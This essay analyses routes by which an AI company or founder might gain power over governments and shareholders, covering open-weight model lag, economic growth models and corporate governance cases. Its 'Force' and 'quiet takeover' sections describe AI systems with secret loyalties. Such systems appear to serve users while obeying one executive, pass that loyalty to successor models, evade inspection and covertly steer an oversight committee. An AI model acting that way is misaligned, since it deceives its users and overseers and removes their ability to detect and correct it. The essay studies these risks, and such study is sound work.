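Governments can also use open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Once a government has a copy, the developer can't switch off or change that copy. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the best open-weight model's score. Other estimates put open-weight models further behind. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see or train on.

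| What the estimate covers | How far open-weight models lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
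| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. An American government that did not trust it with sensitive work would have to use Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind the leaders.

The gap between proprietary and open-weight models has opened and closed several times. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a score of 75.7, against 39.9 for Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of 2023. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. A year ago the average lag was around three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and it has probably grown a little since.

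All these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so a government choosing among open-weight models could be further behind than the table suggests. Outsiders also can't tell how far apart the companies' private models are, which is the gap that would matter most in an intelligence explosion. Still, nothing public suggests that any company is even six months ahead of its closest rival.

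### Dependence

Cotra argues that society will need AI to protect itself against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already need AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow. If small drones could find and kill anyone anywhere, the police might need drones and AI surveillance of their own, and every army would need AI to defend itself against other armies' AI.

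Software security shows how soon this can happen. Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users. Bogaart and colleagues reported that in offline tests, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used such fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed on Google's Chrome. GLM 5.3 is about half a year behind the best models at hacking, so defenders may need AI even against attackers whose models are well behind the best.

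If three companies sell AI systems of similar quality, a government can avoid depending on any one of them by buying from all three and using each system to check the others. Cotra worries that after an intelligence explosion, one company's AI might be so much better that no other system could defend against it. Society might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the AI put orders from the company's chief executive above the normal chain of command, she writes, the result would be like a government run by foreign double agents.

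Some armed forces have already relied on a single founder's company. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Ukraine's forces used Starlink heavily and had no comparable alternative, so Musk alone could hinder a military operation. But his refusal gave him no say in how Ukraine was governed, and by June 2023 the Pentagon had its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine.

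A company that threatened to switch off a government's AI would also be taking a large risk. Its data centres stand on land that some state controls, and soldiers could seize them. The threat works only if the AI would refuse to serve whoever seized the data centres, or if the government feared that the AI would turn against them. Dependence therefore gives a company bargaining power, but to control a government the company would also need AI that stays loyal to it despite legal orders or military force.

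As a solution, Cotra prefers rules about what companies may keep to themselves and whom their models must obey to keeping several companies level with one another. She points out that keeping them level is hard to arrange and would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A company that made itself indispensable would still be bargaining with governments, but economic growth might let it become bigger than all of them without threatening anyone. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility for countries and, in an appendix, for a single company.

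Output has doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio of their sizes doesn't change. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and would stay that way if both grew at the same rate.

AI that could do physical as well as mental work might change this. At present a country can't use its profits to produce more adult workers next year. With AGI and robots, it could turn output directly into more labour, which would produce more output and then more labour again. Growth would get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with the equation

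*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is the economy's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Under this equation, the growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Take two economies with outputs of 2 and 1, let *k* be 0.01 and measure time in years.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's yearly growth rate |
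|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

The larger economy takes 25 years to go from twice to three times the size of the smaller one, but between years 40 and 49 the ratio rises from 6 to 51. In year 50 the equation makes the larger economy's output infinite, which is impossible, so the model must break down before then, but the argument only requires it to hold until the leader is far ahead. Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to become almost the whole world economy. He finds it plausible that output could even double in weeks at the limits of technology, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

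### Why the leader would need more than half

The two economies above have no contact with each other. If countries trade, their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. Suppose the economy of 2 faces two economies of 1.5 that trade freely with each other and so grow as a single economy of 3. After 30 years, the largest single economy has grown to 5, while the bloc has grown to 30 because it started larger.

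The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

No country makes everything it needs, so leaving the world trading system would hurt any country's economy. Advanced chips, for example, depend on companies in many countries. But if a break cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half afterwards, and it could use this to demand better terms. It could also withdraw gradually. If output were doubling every few months, a country might accept a few weeks of slower growth in exchange for permanent dominance.

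Davidson is more convinced by the objection that followers can copy technology the leader had to discover. Copying is part of the reason Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques, and a customer can take a robot apart to see how it works. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to German factories, which already exist and have workers, and the new machines would then be built in Germany too. A government determined to outgrow the world would have to block many of these sales against its own companies' wishes, which would make the country poorer for a while.

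Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to prevent copying. He deliberately excludes the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. This is a very large omission, because a nuclear power that expected to become irrelevant within a few years would have a strong reason to act while it still could.

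### Could a single company do it?

No company earns even 1 per cent of the world's annual output, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out, so a company would start much further than the United States from producing half of it. The appendix to Davidson's essay describes two steps by which a company might get there.

The company would first gain a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the chips. If AI did most of the world's mental work, the company would control nearly all of that work. But AI can't make steel or assemble robots without machines, so the company would next need more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, equipment and infrastructure).

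The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year would take centuries to buy half of it. Instead it would have to build robots and factories that make more robots and factories. Davidson generously supposes that it starts with $1 trillion of such capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

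$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

This is more than everyone else has, but the result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the capital doubled every three months, the company would have only $8 trillion after nine months and would need more than two years to pass $400 trillion. If it doubled once a year, that would take more than eight years. Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and said he would bet against anything as fast as a month. He later added that the company would probably have AI well beyond AGI by this point, because an intelligence explosion would come first, and that this made fast enough doubling more plausible.

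The length of the monopoly matters just as much. The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the frontier, and the leading companies are closer to one another than that. In three months, even monthly doubling would turn $1 trillion into only $8 trillion, or 2 per cent of what the rest of the world has. To gain much more, a company would have to be much further ahead than any is today, or stop its rivals from catching up.

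Suppliers could also hold back the leading AI company. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the leader would progress faster with its help. ASML could demand a large share of the profits in return, or wait a few months and deal with the next company to develop similar AI. A sufficiently advanced AI might find another way to make the machines, but rediscovering decades of practical knowledge would take time, and the leader would need to finish before its competitors caught up.

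A company has one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, while a government has to restrain many competing businesses. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, but he calls the possibility "surprisingly plausible". His scenario also requires governments not to intervene while a private company builds more industrial capacity than any of them has. That capacity could produce weapons, so governments would have strong reason to intervene long before the company reached half of world output.

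If a company or country got that far ahead, it might use resources in space to make its lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. Followers would normally catch up once technology stopped improving, but they could not if the leader had already claimed most of the solar system.

### Force

A company could overthrow one government without outproducing the world. Coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions, because those soldiers kept the others from intervening. Coups are rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Forethought worries that automated forces might remove the need to persuade soldiers.

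The company could build its own weapons. AI could design them and run the factories, leaving few human workers to warn anyone. Cotra thinks that a company with sole use of a vast superintelligent workforce might quickly develop weapons that threatened even the American armed forces. It could do this even if the state had never bought its AI. But weapons need materials, electricity and space, and testing them attracts attention. Like the growth route, this one depends on how quickly AI can turn ideas into physical objects. The company would probably be discovered if building an arsenal took two years, but perhaps not if it took two weeks.

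The company might instead gain control of weapons that the state already has. It could do this through AI systems with secret loyalties, which are disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve their users. Such a system would resemble a spy, and developers who copied it could create a whole workforce of spies. If it helped to build its successors, it could also pass the loyalty on to them. Forethought fears that a loyalty introduced inside a company could reach military systems this way years later, when nobody in the armed forces would have reason to look for it. A company with a large enough lead in hacking might also take over military systems that it had not built.

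In April 2025, when the report appeared, researchers had trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. It also took a lot of technical work, so a chief executive could hardly have done it alone. Better AI would make secret loyalties easier to create and harder to notice, but it would also give investigators better tools. It is unknown which side would gain more. That may again depend on the size of the lead, because a government is at a disadvantage if it has to inspect the best AI in the world using much weaker AI.

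Secret loyalties could lead to a military coup only if the state had also given autonomous systems enough weapons to overpower its human soldiers. Armed forces will be cautious about this, though fear of a rival's automated army could make them hurry. Without those weapons, a disloyal AI could still give bad advice or leak secrets, but it could not take over the government by force.

Forethought thinks that if the coup took place in the United States, and the country had much better AI than any other, the new rulers might go on to control the rest of the world. But other states would still have nuclear weapons, even if American AI systems were loyal to the new rulers.

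### The quiet takeover

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is the best-known attempt to estimate the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator. The group forecasts the development of AI and is known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Its members' guesses range from 2 to 20 per cent, provided that AI itself does not take over first. Their guesses would be higher if they also counted a small group seizing power.

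In their story, the chief executive of an imaginary company called OpenBrain wants to cure cancer and fix climate change, and he is afraid that the government will panic and push him aside. With the help of an AI that has already replaced most of his researchers, he makes the company's future systems secretly loyal to him. The president then sets up a committee to oversee the company and takes away the chief executive's special powers, but the committee gets its advice from an AI that works for the chief executive.

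Over the next year in the scenario, the government gives OpenBrain its rivals' computers to stay ahead of China. OpenBrain's AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces, and quietly makes the man who controls it more popular. He could launch a coup but never needs to. He fills the president's staff with his own people and ends up like a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan while the emperor kept his title.

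The story combines the routes. The state depends on OpenBrain's AI, the AI is secretly loyal, and its hidden control of weapons is kept in reserve. Economic growth then makes the arrangement last. The story doesn't quite end in a singleton, because China keeps a weaker superintelligence and negotiates a deal to divide the Earth and space. The AI Futures Project thinks that complete world domination would be more likely if OpenBrain's AI were much stronger than China's and if attack were easier than defence.

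The scenario rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers learn in time how to give AI the goals they intend it to have.
2. Checking what goals an AI has remains difficult, or the people who should check fail to do so, and nobody discovers the plot.
3. One company and one country have a commanding lead.
4. The chief executive wants power enough to seize it when he has the chance.

The first two assumptions are in tension, because it is hard to see how developers could be confident they had given an AI the right goals if nobody can tell what its goals are. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, but says that many people at frontier AI companies seem to believe both. Both could be true if training reliably gave an AI the intended goals but outsiders had no way to detect them. The chief executive could then infer the AI's goals from what he had asked for, while an inspector who didn't know what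 that was would see only that the AI behaved well.

But he wouldn't be able to inspect it either. From the outside, an AI that helps him take power looks the same as one that is using him and will discard him later. He would have to be extremely confident in a training method whose results he couldn't check. The AI Futures Project hopes this might deter some people, but it might not deter a founder who made his fortune by taking risks that others thought foolish.

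The assumption about goals may fail in another way. Many safety researchers doubt that developers will solve this problem in time. If it proved so hard that governments had to slow all developers down, officials would probably be watching the companies closely. The AI Futures Project thinks a takeover by a chief executive would be less likely in that case.

OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals when it gets rid of them. No company is known to have a lead that large now, so the third assumption does not hold yet. However, an intelligence explosion could turn even a short lead into a commanding one.

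The range of 2 to 20 per cent is the judgement of one team whose members already take this danger seriously, not the result of a calculation. The highest guess is ten times the lowest. The range also assumes that AI does not take over, so someone who put the chance of an AI takeover at 50 per cent would have to halve both figures, to 1 and 10 per cent. The guesses cover every way a chief executive might become dictator, so they are not the probability of this particular scenario. They are better evidence that informed people think the danger is worth preventing than of how large it is.

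### What each route needs

| Route | What must be true | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The state can't protect itself without one company's AI, has no adequate substitute, and can't make the AI obey it | Several companies sell AI of similar quality |
| Economic growth | The company keeps a monopoly on the best AI while its robots and factories double every month or so, and suppliers and governments let it continue | No monopoly, and no factories that can copy themselves |
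| Building weapons | AI can design and produce a decisive arsenal before anyone notices or intervenes | No AI company is known to have such an arsenal |
| Secret loyalties | The state gives AI control of important systems, the loyalty works as intended, and inspectors miss it | No known case in a government's systems |

A company would probably need the smallest lead if it sought power by selling a government AI that was secretly loyal to the company. It would only have to stay ahead until the government had bought the AI and the AI had passed the government's inspections. After that, the government's own money and authority would help the company keep its position. By comparison, a company trying to outgrow the world would have to stay ahead until it owned more than everyone else, and one building an arsenal would have to stay ahead until the weapons were ready.

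## How might a founder act against the company's own shareholders?

A founder who secretly trained an AI to be loyal to him would deceive his shareholders as well as the government that bought the AI. The shareholders would own a company whose most valuable product obeyed the founder personally.

Shareholders mostly want their shares to gain value. A founder wants that too, because most of his wealth is usually in the company, but he may also want to stay in charge, pursue a mission that might never pay, or have power for its own sake. Musk's pay at SpaceX combines these aims. Ervine (2026) explains in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* that Musk keeps a billion of his restricted shares only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. Shareholders gain if the company reaches those values, but the colony is Musk's own goal and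 could cost them a great deal. The prospectus disclosed this goal before they bought shares, so they can hardly complain that he misled them.

### Giving up profit

Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends in 1916, although his company was making huge profits. He said he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10 per cent of the company and had their own car business, sued him. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends, ruling that a business exists mainly to make money for its shareholders. But the court refused to stop Ford's expansion plans, saying that judges are not business experts. Ford then announced he would start a new company to make an even cheaper car. Faced with the prospect of their company competing against its own founder, the minority shareholders sold him their shares within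 months.

Modern courts are even less willing to interfere. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted in good faith, with adequate information and in the company's interest. A shareholder who sues must overcome that presumption, so a founder can usually give up profit if he offers some business reason. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines a company having to explain to investors that it gave up billions of dollars because there was a 40 per cent chance that its AI models were conscious or otherwise mattered morally. An ordinary board has considerable freedom to make such choices, and the board of a public benefit corporation has more.

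A company that kept its best AI for internal use would also give up profit, because customers would have paid for it. Shareholders might eventually gain if the AI sped up the company's research. But a founder who was preparing to seize power would also keep the AI internal and say it was for research. Outside shareholders would not know how good the model was or what it was doing, so they could not tell which motive the founder had. Directors can ask more questions, but Musk chooses the directors at SpaceX.

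### Moving the business elsewhere

Directors and officers normally may not take their company's business opportunities for themselves, but a founder with several companies can shift a lot of value between them before anyone stops him.

In 2011 Yahoo, which owned about 43 per cent of the Chinese company Alibaba, revealed that Alibaba had transferred its payment business, Alipay, to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Yahoo said it had learned of the transfer only afterwards. Alibaba replied that its directors had discussed the matter years earlier, and that Chinese rules made it hard for a foreign-owned company to get a payment licence. Under a settlement that July, Ma's company kept Alipay, and Alibaba would receive between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay was later listed or sold.

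The main dispute of this kind in AI has been over Musk's dealings between Tesla and xAI. He launched xAI in July 2023, while Tesla was developing AI for cars and robots. In January 2024, when he had about 13 per cent of Tesla's votes, he wrote that he was uncomfortable making it a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 per cent, which was "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Fortune (2024) quoted his warning that he would otherwise prefer to build products outside Tesla. An officer owes the company loyalty and is not supposed to bargain with it by threatening to take its opportunities elsewhere. Governance experts thought the warning might conflict with his duties as chief executive, according to BusinessLIVE (2024).

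Musk said he was protecting himself from removal. Fortune (2025) reported that he feared being "easily ousted by activist shareholders", but also that he accepted Tesla's board should be able to fire him if he went "crazy". SpaceX's board does not have the power to fire him in that case.

Nvidia emails made public in June 2024 showed Musk redirecting thousands of AI chips from Tesla to xAI and his social network, X. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. That month a pension fund and two other shareholders sued him, alleging that he had built a competitor with Tesla's people and resources. He had already answered a complaint about xAI hiring a Tesla engineer by saying that the engineer was about to leave for OpenAI anyway.

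Tesla's shareholders voted in November 2025 on a non-binding proposal to invest in xAI. It received more votes for than against, but failed because Tesla's rules counted the many abstentions as votes against. Two months later, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI anyway. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Tesla's stake became a small stake in SpaceX.

SpaceX's shareholders have less protection from such dealings than Tesla's do. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned them that Musk may own businesses that compete with SpaceX and may send acquisitions or new technology to his other companies. SpaceX's charter gives up the company's claim to some of these opportunities, and investors accept those terms when they buy shares. The charter doesn't let Musk take what SpaceX already owns, such as its AI models. But if he learned of a promising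 new way to train AI, he might be free to develop it outside SpaceX.

### A merger that would settle the argument

Musk could get much more than 25 per cent of the voting power over Tesla's business by merging it with SpaceX. He had about 85 per cent of the votes at SpaceX but about 20 per cent at Tesla. In October 2026 each company formed a special committee of independent directors to consider a merger, which would create a business worth about $3.5 trillion. *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn't Elon Musk* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Musk called himself a "conflicted party" and could not sit on either committee.

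If the two companies were worth the same and Tesla's shareholders received SpaceX shares with one vote each, Musk would have roughly 70 per cent of the merged company's votes. Dow (2026), *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, describes the merger as the latest of Musk's attempts to gain total control of Tesla. The merger's supporters expect the companies to save money by sharing engineers, technology and research budgets, which could be true even if Musk is also seeking control.

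Tesla's shareholders can still reject the merger. Musk said it needs a majority of all Tesla's shares, so an unvoted share counts as a vote against. If his own fifth counts towards the total, he needs a little less than two-fifths of the rest. A finance professor told Chittum that there would probably be some resistance if SpaceX paid only the market price, but none if it offered 20 to 40 per cent more, so many shareholders would apparently give up their say over a robot maker for a good price.

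Legal experts in The Business Times' *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) said that shareholders who voted against a merger could do little afterwards. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reported that the companies had still not agreed on terms when Tesla's shareholders met on December 3.

### Shares and pay that keep the founder in control

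A founder can also ask for pay in shares, which increases his votes along with his wealth. In 2018 Tesla granted Musk options that were later worth about $56 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued. In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the leading American court for company disputes, cancelled the award. It found that Musk had controlled Tesla for this deal, although he owned only about 22 per cent, and that the directors had not really bargained with him.

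Tesla's shareholders approved Musk's 2018 pay award a second time in June 2024 and agreed to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025 (Sherman and Neely, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award*, 2025). The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported Musk's side, welcomed the return of pay that "shareholders awarded and Musk earned" (*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute*, 2025). But the court decided only that cancelling the whole award was the wrong remedy. It left the finding about Musk's control intact (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Ruling Mollifies Controllers, Shields Chancery*, 2026).

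By then Tesla's shareholders had approved an even larger award, with more than three-quarters of the votes. It could give Musk another 12 per cent of Tesla, worth about $1 trillion, if he meets every target. He had told investors that he did not want to build a "robot army" without strong influence over it. The shareholders freely chose an award that may give him the votes he had demanded.

Zuckerberg already controls Meta, so he has tried to keep that control while selling shares. He owns 13 per cent of the company and has 61 per cent of the votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares. Every shareholder will get one for each share they own, and Meta can then pay staff and raise money by issuing these shares without reducing Zuckerberg's voting majority.

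Gerut (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that Zuckerberg wanted to keep control while funding his charity and preparing for a possible wealth tax. Meta also needed money for AI, but this was a weaker reason for the new share structure, because the company could have raised about $700 billion under the old one before he lost his majority. The talks with directors grew so tense that their committee discussed resigning. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his new shares freely, but he must sell or convert one voting share for each additional new share he sells. The new shares will make up half of his holding, so he can reduce his stake by a tenth, to about 12 per cent, without losing any votes.

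Facebook, as Meta was then called, had tried something similar in 2016. Shareholders sued, and their lawyers obtained text messages that Marc Andreessen had sent Zuckerberg during the negotiations. Andreessen sat on the committee that was supposed to bargain with Zuckerberg on the shareholders' behalf, but in the texts he told Zuckerberg which arguments were working. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

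### What can shareholders do in court?

When a founder wrongs his company, the company can sue him, but directors who depend on him are unlikely to authorize the suit. A derivative suit lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

The business judgment rule protects directors less when a controlling owner is on both sides of a deal. Delaware judges traditionally made such an owner prove that the price and the negotiations were fair, unless the deal had gone through strict safeguards. When Tesla bought SolarCity in 2016, for example, Musk was the largest shareholder of both companies. He won the shareholders' lawsuit in 2022 because the judge found the price fair, though the judge also thought Musk had been too involved in the negotiations.

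In March 2025 Delaware made shareholder suits over deals with a controlling owner harder to win. Such a deal is now generally protected if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve it. A deal to take the company private still needs both approvals to be protected. According to Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026), directors and controlling owners who meet these conditions face neither damages nor a court order undoing the deal. Andreessen's text messages are a good reason to doubt that a committee's approval is always enough to protect shareholders.

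The same law narrowed the definition of a controlling owner, so someone with less than a third of the votes no longer counts as one unless he can choose most of the board. A founder of a Delaware company in the position Musk held at Tesla in 2018 would no longer face the stricter test at all.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026. In *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), Debevoise welcomed the clearer rules after several years of upheaval. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform had opposed the changes. Writing for the group in *Who Will Control AI?*, Renta (2025) said that Delaware acted after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies elsewhere, and that such laws were putting AI in the hands of a few individuals.

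Texas goes further by letting a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent, for bringing a derivative suit. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it. Tesla adopted the 3 per cent threshold in 2025. Tornetta sued with nine shares, but a shareholder like him would now need to gather almost 119 million. At SpaceX, which has the same threshold, 3 per cent was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. A few large fund managers might own that much, but they seldom sue. A federal district court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company.

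Under Texas law, a shareholder who owns enough shares to sue must also show that a breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. This rule would protect a founder who was merely reckless, but one who stole the company's best AI could be held liable if a shareholder with enough shares found out and sued in time.

SpaceX's shareholders cannot propose a vote on most matters without asking Musk for his support. They must have held 3 per cent of the voting shares for six months, and must seek the support of holders with at least 67 per cent of the votes. Musk has more than 80 per cent.

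SpaceX has also barred class actions, in which many shareholders sue together. Someone who bought 100 shares at $135 and lost half the money through fraud would have a claim of $6,750, which is far less than a serious securities case costs. Lawyers take such cases because a class action lets them represent thousands of people at once.

SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all disputes with shareholders to the Texas Business Court, which opened in 2024. Only federal courts can hear claims under the main law against fraud in share trading, so the bylaws send those claims to private arbitration. The law professor Mohsen Manesh argues in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that the arbitration rules copy almost everything about a federal lawsuit except the class action, including a possible court review similar to an appeal. He also notes a drawback for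 SpaceX, which could end a class action with one settlement but might have to fight individual claims one by one.

The US securities regulator cleared the way for such rules in September 2025, when it stopped treating mandatory arbitration as a reason to delay a listing. Delaware responded by banning companies incorporated there from forcing shareholders to arbitrate disputes over how a company is run. Courts have not yet decided whether SpaceX's rules are valid. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the validity of a ban on class actions even outside arbitration is especially uncertain because no appeals court has settled the question under Texas law.

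Tesla's move to Texas has already affected older cases. In April 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed three derivative suits against Musk and Tesla's directors because Tesla's shareholders had agreed that such disputes would be heard in Texas. They had done so hours after the last suit was filed. The investors who sued argued that Texas law was worse for them, but the judge was "loath to second-guess" the shareholders' choice, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse”* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026) reported that the investors appealed in May.

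### What happened when overseers tried to act

Courts are slow, so investors and directors have sometimes tried to remove a founder themselves.

In June 2017 five large investors in Uber demanded that Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and chief executive, resign. Uber was in trouble over sexual harassment and a lawsuit about stolen self-driving technology. Kalanick's shares carried extra votes, but he still had only about 16 per cent of the votes, while the investors had about 40 per cent. He resigned the same day. He kept his seat on the board, and that September he appointed two directors without consulting the other members. But a deal with the Japanese investor SoftBank ended the extra votes a few months later. The investors succeeded because Kalanick could not outvote them and they were willing to act together.

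Adam Neumann held a majority of the votes at the office company WeWork. He had leased WeWork buildings that he partly owned, and one of his companies had charged it $5.9 million for the right to the word "We", though he later returned the money. When WeWork tried to go public in 2019, investors who read about its losses and Neumann's powers refused to pay anything close to the $47 billion at which SoftBank had valued it, and the listing collapsed. Neumann could have replaced the directors, but he agreed to step down in September because WeWork was running out of money and SoftBank was the likeliest source of more. SoftBank then offered him a package worth up to $1.7 billion as part of its rescue.

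So a founder with voting control still faces pressure from investors if the company needs their money. Investors who distrust the founder can refuse to lend or buy new shares. AI companies need a lot of outside money at present. Even Meta spent $2.1 billion more than it brought in during the third quarter of 2026, largely because of data centres. But investors would lose this influence when they most needed it, once AI had made the company rich enough to pay for its own growth.

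OpenAI's board had an unusually clear right to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not make the dismissal last. On November 17, 2023, it fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day. By the next day, investors and employees were pressing for both men's return, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). On November 20, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, said it would hire the two men to lead a new research group. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it would have jobs for everyone.

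By then the board had appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Altman returned on November 22 with a new board that included only one of the old directors.

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. Microsoft's offer let employees leave without losing their careers. Many also had a financial reason to want him back, because his dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board might have done better if it had explained its accusation in detail. An outside law firm later concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him.

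OpenAI's investors supported Sam Altman, the co-founder its board had just dismissed. The board's duty was to a nonprofit mission, and the investors thought the board was about to destroy the company they had funded. If AI systems had been doing the employees' work, the outcome would have depended on whether those systems obeyed the board or Altman.

### The lawsuit that came too late

Musk's suit against OpenAI was also about whether its leaders had betrayed the people who funded it, though he sued as a donor, not a shareholder. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk, who now owned a competitor, was trying to slow OpenAI down.

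OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours in May 2026 and found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The trial therefore did not settle which side was right. OpenAI had argued that he had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, The Free Press Journal reported. Fortune (2026) quoted the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Musk said he would appeal and insisted that the only open question was when his former partners had stolen a charity.

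Someone who waits for proof of betrayal before suing may be too late, but suing earlier may mean going to court with little proof. In an emergency, a judge can freeze a deal within days, but only if somebody knows about the deal and asks. Musk's federal case took almost two years to reach a verdict, which would be far too slow during an intelligence explosion.

### What is a share worth without a state?

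Suppose a founder stopped holding shareholder meetings. A shareholder could ask a judge to order one. If the founder ignored the order, the judge could fine the company, and if it did not pay, officials could seize its bank accounts. If he still refused, the police could arrest him. Every step depends on the state being stronger than the company. If the state could no longer enforce shareholders' rights, their shares would only be a record of what the company had promised them.

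If a company put itself beyond the reach of governments, courts could not enforce its shareholders' rights, and they would get only what the founder chose to give them. Until then, the founder could treat them lawfully and obey every court order, so they might never have grounds to sue while a lawsuit could still work. Even a company that depended on its home state could lose control of distant agents, as the East India Company did when its officials in India disobeyed orders from London.

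The founder's own position also depends on the law. Musk's ten votes per share are legal rights, and nobody would have to count them if the courts lost their power. He would then need another way to make sure that the company's employees, machines and AI obeyed him and not, say, the head of security or the engineer who trained the AI. A founder who plans to defy the law therefore has a strong reason to make the AI personally loyal to him first, and directors have a strong reason to check whether he has done so.

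The ruler might keep paying shareholders. Autocrats often protect investors because they want more investment, and a company that captured one state might keep its courts running for the same reason. But a company whose robots could build more robots and factories would not need investors. Shareholders would then depend on the ruler's generosity, though they might not need much of it. Bostrom calculates that if one person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 per cent of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems.

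### Would shareholders mind?

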